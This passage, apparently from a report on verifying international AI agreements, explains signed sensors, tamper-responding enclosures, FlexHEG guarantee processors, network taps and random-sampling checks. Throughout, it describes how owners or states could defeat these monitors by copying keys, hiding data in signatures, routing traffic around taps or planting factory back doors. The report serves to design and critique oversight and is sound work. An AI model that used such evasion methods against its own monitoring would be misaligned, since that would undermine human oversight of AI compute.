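2. For the second half, it needs a number that makes 3 × 6 + 9 × (second half) end in the digit 1, which is the reading. The answer is 7, because 18 + 63 = 81.
3. The host checks the signature with the public key, 8. It calculates 8⁶ × 6⁷ and divides by 11, which leaves a remainder of 2. This matches 2 raised to the power of the reading, so the signature is valid.
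4. The monitor knows the private key. It asks which number, multiplied by 7 and added to 18, gives a result ending in 1. Only 9 works.

The host has no practical way to tell that the 9 wasn't random. In the full-sized method, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

An AI chip that signed its reports like this could leak its owner's trade secrets even if the owner read the reports first. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a similar check in the Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads, where the host reviews the signed data before the monitor sees them. Such a review catches anything improper in the open message but not secrets hidden in the choice of signature. A safer design would use a method with only one valid signature for each message, such as the plain RSA in the earlier examples, so that the signer has nothing to choose.

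### A signature from each side

A single private key creates a further problem if the monitor built the sensor and kept a copy of the key. The monitor could then forge a record of an explosion and accuse the host. A host that had tested a bomb could also claim that the monitor forged the evidence, and other countries would have no way to tell who was lying.

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, one from each party. An American unit might sign the reading, a Soviet unit sign the result, and a neutral country add a third signature. Each country has to trust only the unit it supplied. A forgery goes undetected only if all the countries take part in it, and none of the data has to be kept secret from anyone.

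After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons considered the technical problem solved. But his solution assumes that the only way to cheat is to interfere with the data. It does nothing about a host that cushions the sensor against tremors. Signatures also don't protect the place where the data end up, and *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, a Sandia paper from 1996, identified the treaty network's data centre as a potential single point of failure.

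The sensor's private key sits for years in a place the host controls. If the host could open the sensor, copy the key and close it again, a cloned sensor could report quiet ground during a test. A seal would reveal this only at the next inspection. A casing that erases the key as soon as somebody breaks in leaves nothing to copy. The sensor also stops sending valid messages, so the monitor knows to investigate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* mentions tamper-proof enclosures for a different treaty task, monitoring disused chemical weapon sites.

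### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would give an AI chip the same two parts, a signing unit and a protective casing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the design and was written for ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

The signing unit is a small separate computer called the guarantee processor. It observes what the AI chip does, checks that against a set of rules, and signs a certificate if the chip followed them. The owner can show the certificate to a rival without revealing anything else about the model. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. The processor then depends much less on the chip's own reports, so it could be fitted to a chip whose maker the rival distrusts.

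One possible rule limits the number of operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of operations and attaches it to any data its chip sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The log therefore lists each chip separately, with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

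The design partly brings back Simmons's problem with shared secrets. To save computation, each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with one temporary key, which it shares with every processor that receives the data. Any recipient could use the key to forge messages from the sender. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that one compromised processor could do this, and suggest that senders also periodically sign a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys.

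### Casings that notice an intruder

A tamper-responding enclosure has fine wires running through its walls and continuously measures their electrical properties. Breaking a wire changes the measurement, which triggers erasure of the keys. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures or voltages. Petrie and Aarne recommend many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the system by attacking a single point. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

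Erasing the keys stops the chip from signing certificates, but its owner can still use it for computing. If the aim is to prevent forbidden training, the enclosure has to destroy the chip too. Engineers could add capacitors to existing hardware to destroy the chip with a high-voltage surge. They could also build fuses throughout a new chip, or put a small heat-producing charge on its surface.

Companies already sell such enclosures for small security devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, probably because secrecy is part of the protection. Rival states would have to accept an enclosure without knowing how it worked,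 or insist on an open design and lose any protection that secrecy gave. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### Keys that come from the casing itself

An enclosure can also act as a physically unclonable function (PUF), producing the key from its own physical variation. Suppose eight wires run through the wall, and each counts as a 1 if it stores more charge than a set level and as a 0 if it stores less. Small manufacturing differences might give one enclosure the key 10110010 and another the key 01100111. The guarantee processor measures the wires when it needs the key, so no memory has to hold it permanently. Someone who drills through the wall changes some of the wires, and the processor can no longer measure the correct key.

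A real enclosure needs many more wires and has to tolerate small changes caused by heat and age. A narrow hole may leave the key intact if the enclosure tolerates too much change, but if it tolerates too little, an honest owner's chip loses its key on a hot day.

A PUF needs no battery, but measuring the wires may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure may still need active sensors. The key also exists briefly in the processor's circuits each time it is used, and an attacker might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the circuits so that nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF first.

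Losing the key also doesn't stop the AI chip unless the chip needs that key to run. The maker could encrypt the chip's firmware with the key, but many chips would use the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one of the maker's employees could leak an unencrypted copy, which would unlock every opened chip of that type. But the leaked firmware would not let anyone forge certificates, because each enclosure would still have a different key.

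### When neither side trusts the factory

Chips that generate their own keys don't fully solve the problem of an untrusted factory. The chip needs unpredictable random numbers, and a factory could install a generator whose output its own government can predict. That government could then calculate the key without touching the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recalls suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers.

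An open design lets both sides look for such flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two public designs for security processors, as possible starting points. Inspectors would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, for example by scanning randomly chosen chips. Chips whose circuits are configured after manufacture could also help, because their regular layout may make hidden additions easier to spot.

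Suspicious states may also want every design choice justified, or may want to develop a new design together. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, because experts have better methods for proving that a circuit is correct than for proving that an enclosure can't be opened.

If the states can't cooperate even that far, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Each bloc would also build one of two nested enclosures. As in Simmons's chain of signatures, each bloc would have to trust only its own parts, and countries outside the blocs only that the two wouldn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent, which they consider bearable.

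The two processors should generate separate keys and both sign each certificate. If Beijing can predict the Chinese processor's key, an American verifier can still rely on the American processor's signature. Both governments also need a reliable list of public keys, because a factory could otherwise record a key it chose itself. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party overseeing production publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

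Requiring two processors to agree also lets each bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor fail. With three processors, the device could follow the majority, but then any two compromised processors could approve a false certificate.

The blocs could instead build the enclosures for each other's chips. China would build them for American chips and the United States for Chinese chips, so each builder would want an enclosure that the user couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend that the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in a processor could let the bloc that built it restrict the other's chips.

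### Changing the rules by quorum

FlexHEG lets the parties change its rules after they have installed the hardware. Without a safeguard, whoever signed the updates could remove every limit or shut down every chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore require signatures from a set number of approvers, such as three of five governments. The guarantee processor calculates a fingerprint of the new software, checks each signature against its list of approvers, ignores duplicates and installs the update once enough approvers have signed.

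A guarantee processor can store all the approvers' public keys, so it can count separate signatures instead of using one threshold signature. Anyone can then see which governments approved an update. Minor changes, such as moving a limit within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing all the software.

An update can also change the list of approvers, which makes even a brief theft of keys dangerous. Someone who held three of the five keys for a day could sign an update naming himself as the only approver. Cancelling the stolen keys would then have no effect on chips that had installed that update. Changes to the list should therefore require more signatures than ordinary updates, and perhaps a waiting period in which the real approvers could object.

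An owner who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install it. That does little harm if the chip only signs certificates, because each certificate can show which version of the rules it covers. To force the change, the approvers would need offline licences that specify a minimum version. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore the new rule for up to three months.

States may also fear that a future majority will use the rules against them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic set of rules that no update can remove, under which a chip would always run at reduced speed. But the approvers couldn't fix a security flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation. Ansari cites an earlier FlexHEG paper that concluded fully automatic checking on the chip was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

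### One protected processor or thousands of exposed blocks

Ansari compares FlexHEG with the thousands of licence-checking blocks in Petrie's embedded design. The blocks provide redundancy, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each one, because protection against power measurements and voltage attacks also takes up space. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor can have much stronger protection, since the designers can concentrate all their defences on one enclosure, but it is also a single point of failure.

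The damage depends on what the attacker learns. One enclosure's key is of little use to an owner with 10,000 chips, but a flaw he can exploit through software would defeat all 10,000. Embedded blocks that share a design are no safer from such a flaw.

Using several designs, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, would limit the damage only if owners couldn't choose among them. Otherwise, an owner would buy the design he knew how to break, much as a thief could join the Secret Network with its weakest type of machine. The treaty body would therefore have to assign the designs at random. It would also have to review several designs, and might examine each less thoroughly.

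Ansari also considers a cheaper option, the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. They were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest against a dishonest owner. He suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for treaties. That division seems right, because a government can investigate a domestic company in ways it can't investigate a rival state.

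### Getting heat and data through the wall

A sealed box around an AI chip has to let out a lot of heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. If the wall of the box runs between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

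A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack. But an intruder who opens it can reach more chips, and the hardware inside is harder to repair. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 97 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first year and would lose about ten chips in three years. Its owner would have to install spares at the start or let inspectors watch whenever somebody opens it.

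The guarantee processor must also keep up with the data. Ansari says that published work has not addressed how checking all the traffic would affect performance, but a year earlier Petrie and Aarne had roughly estimated what encrypting it would take on an H100.

| Data to encrypt | Speed | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5 per cent |
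| Traffic over the fast links between nearby chips | 900 gigabytes a second | 3 per cent |
| Traffic between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11 per cent |

These figures suggest that a guarantee processor is affordable at the edge of the network but costly next to the memory. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card, which already handles up to 100 gigabytes a second and which a third party could replace. However, traffic on the fast links doesn't pass through the network card, so dozens of chips in one rack could work together undetected. The card can read the chips' memory, but a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify what it reads.

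### Stopping a state or catching it afterwards

Ansari favours tamper-evident enclosures for treaties, on the model of nuclear inspection. Such an enclosure only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it, whereas a tamper-proof one would have to keep a state out.

Tamper evidence works well when cheating requires many chips. Suppose a state opens 500 enclosures and an inspector has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each one. Inspecting all the state's enclosures would give about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one, and inspecting a random tenth of them would give about a 39 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about Cold War seals, which experts could apparently defeat one at a time but probably not across a large part of a data centre. With a batch key, however, opening one enclosure would be enough, and a full inspection would have only a 1 per cent chance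 of detecting it.

Tamper evidence will not deter a state that has decided to leave the treaty, because that state can open every enclosure at once and let the inspectors see. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence enough for checking how chips have been used, but want the enclosure to disable the chip when a treaty limits future use. That would require an enclosure able to withstand a state, and no public evidence shows that one exists. States would be wise to use FlexHEG to detect violations before relying on it to prevent them.

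Automatically destroying chips has its own risks. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a country with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 of them annually. The country could also hide a few real break-ins among the false alarms. False alarms would do much less damage if the design erased the keys and left the chip intact, because inspectors could examine the chip and give it new keys.

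Neither standard helps against a back door that a state added to the chips before anyone sealed the enclosures. The enclosures would be intact, and only examining the chips could reveal the back door.

### Prototypes in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Engineers had built some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and an experimental enclosure that uses radio waves to detect intrusion, though its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Ansari gives a lower rating, speculative, to using several governments' signatures to control training, which has no prototype at all.

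Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They divided the work into four projects, covering the enclosure, the guarantee processor, an accurate record of each computation and automatic checks of that record. Their estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they expected the programme to cost between $10 million and $100 million. If the parts fitted easily into existing servers, deployment could follow within two to four years.

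If chip makers had to build the system into new products, it would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The tamper-evident enclosure is the quickest part, at two to ten person-years, because it can use the same kinds of seals and cameras as nuclear inspections.

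## Verification that does not rest on the chip's own key

A state may be able to copy a guarantee processor's signing key despite the enclosure around it. Some researchers have therefore looked for evidence that would still be useful if an owner had copied every key in his chips, such as a recording of network traffic, a power meter's readings or an employee's testimony. Most recording devices need secret keys of their own, but a cheat would have to defeat several unrelated systems at once.

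### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that states could combine. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, because smaller ones could go undetected within the margin of error.

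An owner can break the rules on such a project in four ways. He can lie about the work he reports, or report forbidden work truthfully and hope nobody objects. He can also run extra work on chips the verifier knows about, or use chips the verifier doesn't know about. A sensible cheat will choose whichever is hardest to detect, so a strong check on three of these does little good if the check on the fourth is weak. Each of the six layers is meant to cover all four.

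| Layer | Evidence | Does it need a secret key in the AI chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Certificates the chip signs about the models, code and data it used | Yes |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | No, but encrypted traffic is useless without the key to read it |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, with a repeat of some of the reported work | No |
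| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, including inconsistent ones | No |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | No |

The last three layers need little new technology, so states could start using them soonest. A large AI project is hard to keep secret because it involves so many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. A state could still give the forbidden part to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. They think states will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

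### When nobody trusts the chip maker

The first layer relies on secure boot, which normally lets a chip start only with system software its maker has signed. If the maker answers to the inspected state, it could sign software that issues false certificates. The chips' own keys are also in doubt, as they are for chips from any untrusted factory.

To stop the maker from misusing its signature, Baker and colleagues propose revoking its signing key, and suggest that the chips could accept a key held by the verifier instead. They note that cryptographic systems commonly allow revocation, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. As with licence keys, this is less reassuring when the chip is in the owner's building. Manufacturers often burn the first start-up program into the chip, where nobody can update it electronically. A dishonest manufacturer could write that program to report that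 the old key had been revoked while still accepting it.

The paper acknowledges that malicious start-up software could hide its own faults. It proposes taking a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and examining the memory under a microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the inspectors might strip many copies at once, each to a different depth. They would also need a new source for the list of approved software fingerprints, which usually comes from the maker. The two parties could produce the list together by simulating a correct start-up.

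Revoking the maker's key also makes the verifier's key more valuable to a thief. If the chips themselves are unsound, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip are easier to replace, and their designers can put security ahead of speed.

### Recording the work outside the chip

A tap on the traffic between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the tap keep random samples or process the data as they pass. A tap on the faster links between individual chips would capture more, but those links are proprietary and would need redesigning.

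Sensors produce much less data, but the data are harder to interpret. If a cluster's power use indicates 950,000 chip-hours of work and its owner has reported 700,000, the other 250,000 are unexplained. But a chip may use less than 1 per cent of its computing capacity or around 90 per cent, depending on the task, so power readings give only a rough estimate of the work done. An owner could also pad his reports with pointless calculations that he never ran.

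Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, works out one such system in detail. It doesn't require any digital chip that both sides trust. It works as follows:

1. A network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, which may contain a few hundred AI chips. It computes a fingerprint of each batch of data and signs it. The tap is too simple to interpret the data, which also leaves little for a hacker to exploit.
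2. The fingerprints leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the verifier receive the same signal. The owner recomputes the fingerprints to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the data, with a list of which fingerprints belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The owner feeds the data behind them into an isolated room in his own data centre.
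5. The owner, the verifier and a third party each rely on a different computer in that room. All three computers check that the data match the fingerprints, run the job again, compare the result with the recorded one and check that the rules allowed the job.
6. If the three computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

Suppose the owner runs a forbidden job on Tuesday and the verifier asks about it on Friday. The verifier has had the fingerprints since Tuesday, and the owner can't make up an innocent job that matches them. If he refuses to hand over the data, he fails the check.

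Both sides have to inspect and trust only simple parts, such as the fibre splitters, which are little more than strands of glass fused together. Cankaya thinks researchers should give up trying to build complex chips that rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control experts have spent three decades trying to build chips that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unaltered and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

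Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, then adds 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,001. AI chips do billions of such sums. According to Cankaya, the owner can make exact repetition possible by recording the type of chip, the software, the model, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. So far there is only a slow demonstration on a small language model.

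### What 300 random checks can find

The verifier can't repeat all the work without a data centre as large as the owner's, so it checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the recorded items is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 per cent of the items are false, the chance that 300 checks find only correct items is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false item.

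| Random checks | Chance of finding a false item if 1 per cent are false | If 0.1 per cent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 95.1 per cent | 25.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 99.996 per cent | 63.2 per cent |
| 3,000 | almost 100 per cent | 95.0 per cent |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the record. Three hundred work as well on a billion items as on a million, so very large data centres need little extra checking. The chance of detection also grows over time. An owner who falsifies 0.1 per cent of his work every day has about a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection through one day of 300 checks, but only a 5 per cent chance over ten days. Cankaya relies on this to deter states that want to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it, since a single failed check could expose them.

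The formula assumes that a check detects any false item it examines. If checks miss half of these items, 300 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues list several ways an owner might fool a check, such as submitting a training program that copies in a finished model hidden in its data. They suggest extra tests for such tricks but admit that nobody knows which tests would be enough.

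How the owner distributes the false items also matters. He might join pieces of two separate training runs and present them as one. Each piece would pass, and only the step at the join would be false. If the record has 10,000 steps, 300 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of including that one. The paper therefore recommends running tests that need little computing on every step, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model. One huge job can also matter more than a thousand small ones, so the verifier would do well to pick items in proportion to the computing they used.

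Honest items sometimes fail too, because of a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. If one in 10,000 failed this way, a verifier making 300 checks a day would get about 11 false alarms a year. A state caught cheating could blame the same kinds of fault. Cankaya says the parties need an agreed procedure for telling error from fraud, but does not specify one.

### Work that never enters the record

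Above all, the arithmetic assumes that the record is complete. Suppose an owner ran a million jobs and the taps recorded 900,000 of them, all honest. The verifier could repeat every recorded job without finding anything wrong, although a tenth of the work was missing from the record.

The owner of a known data centre might send data around the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use sensors, filters and jamming signals to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, which is easier than stopping them altogether. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day, so the limit does much more to prevent someone from secretly exporting a model than from secretly using one.

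The draft offers no way to find data centres the verifier doesn't know about, so a state could let the taps record everything in its declared buildings and do its forbidden training elsewhere. The draft also doesn't explain how to install the equipment securely, though an owner might find it easiest to tamper with the equipment during installation.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden data centres by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. One study they cite estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023. If 1 per cent of 4 million registered chips, or 40,000, were missing, 300 checks would probably reveal it, but 40,000 chips are enough for a very large project. Inspectors would need 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 4,000 were missing. Even then, they would miss any chips that a factory had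 never registered and older chips that nobody had tracked down.

Human evidence is most useful for finding what satellites and inspectors miss. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and any of their staff could reveal the project. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from their own work.

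### Where the secrets return

Cankaya's taps sign their fingerprints, and the draft suggests that they could also sign a running summary, which would show whether the owner had dropped any fingerprints on the way to the verifier. An owner who copied a tap's key could disconnect the tap and have an ordinary computer sign in its place. He couldn't invent results freely, because the verifier might ask to repeat any job in the false record, but he could leave jobs out. If he ran 1,000 jobs and signed fingerprints only for the 600 legal ones, he would pass every check. The verifier can sample only jobs that are in the record, so it has no way to test the assumption that the record is complete, which a stolen tap key makes unsafe.

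The scope of the theft depends on how many devices share the key. If each tap covers 400 chips, a company with 200,000 chips has 500 taps. Stealing one tap's own key would let the company hide work on 0.2 per cent of its chips, while stealing a batch key would let it hide work on all of them. Ideally, each tap would also contain several processors from different suppliers that compare their fingerprints, so a thief would need a key from each. The design also relies on guards or cameras to watch the taps and their cables.

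A camera that sends pictures to inspectors abroad has the same weakness, because it needs a key to sign them. Without a signature, the owner could send old footage. An electronic seal that reports remotely also needs a key. An inspector who visits the building can examine a seal without any signature, but needs a trustworthy record of how the seal looked when it was new.

The computers in the isolated room hold no key that would let the owner forge a record, but they need a rule for which checking software to accept. They could run only programs that both parties had signed. As with Simmons's sensors, stealing one party's key would then gain a thief nothing. The thief would need both keys to install a program that approved everything.

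The verifier's choice of samples must also stay secret until the fingerprints have arrived. If a random number generator picks the samples, anyone who copies its seed can work out in advance which items the verifier will check, and falsify only the others. The verifier can avoid this by drawing fresh random numbers after each batch of fingerprints arrives.

### What makes the layers independent

Six layers provide six chances of detection only if they fail for different reasons. A network tap and a power meter are fairly independent because they measure different things. An owner who diverts traffic around the tap still uses electricity. The two devices are more independent if different companies make them and different organisations maintain them, so that one bribed technician or faulty design can't affect both.

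Suppose each of the six layers has an even chance of missing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 1 in 64. Suppose also that the computers analysing the evidence for all three technical layers come from one supplier that the violator controls. Only the three human layers are left, and the chance of a miss rises to 1 in 8. If the violator has also confined the project to a few loyal staff, whistleblowing and interviews will probably both fail. That leaves only national intelligence, with a 1 in 2 chance of a miss.

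Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some of them share parts. The tap and sensor layers both send their data to secured computers for analysis, and both may depend on the same tracking of chips to find hidden data centres. The layers can also interfere with each other, because the encryption that protects data in the first layer can make the taps useless unless the owner switches it off or shares the keys with computers that he can watch.

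The hardest supplier to avoid may be the maker of the AI chips. To repeat the owner's work quickly, the verifier may want the same kind of chip, and a back door could make both chips give the same false result. In Cankaya's design, a simple, trusted computer gives the verifier's fast chip the job without the owner's claimed answer, so the chip can't copy it, but this doesn't protect against a shared back door. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert the program to run on the verifier's hardware, or running the work on devices from several suppliers, since back doors that different makers installed separately are unlikely to produce the same false result.

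The human layers can also protect the technical ones. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told the RAND researchers that changing an existing design requires several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail. A state that wanted to add a back door would have to involve people who might report it.

### Cost, intrusion and confidentiality

A sensor or tap for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues suggest using one per server rack where a larger margin of error is acceptable. Cankaya thinks states and companies will probably accept a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a $30,000 chip, 1 per cent is $300, though the draft doesn't show that a complete system could meet that target. At that price, monitoring 4 million chips would cost $1.2 billion,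 compared with $120 billion to replace them.

Cankaya's system would be intrusive because it needs continuous monitoring of the data centre's perimeter, everyone who enters and the devices they touch. The owner may suspect the inspectors of spying and could therefore insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked alongside the host's representatives for decades. Baker and colleagues would also limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions, and they recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

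Confidentiality may be the most difficult objection, because the verifier's computers would handle the owner's models and customer data. In Cankaya's design, this data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form, and the owner can check everything that does leave. A malicious computer could still leak one bit each time it deliberately gave a wrong answer and delayed a verdict, so the parties would agree on a limit to such faults.

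As a fallback, Cankaya proposes replacing the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. One existing method takes about 13 minutes on a single GPU to prove the result of one request to a fairly small language model. At that speed, 100 GPUs out of a fleet of 200,000 could do this for nearly 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the recorded requests were false.

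Larger models would take more resources to check, and the proofs don't yet reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers. The proofs would prevent the verifier's computers from accessing the owner's secrets, but the taps would still have to record all the work, and the taps' keys would still need protection.
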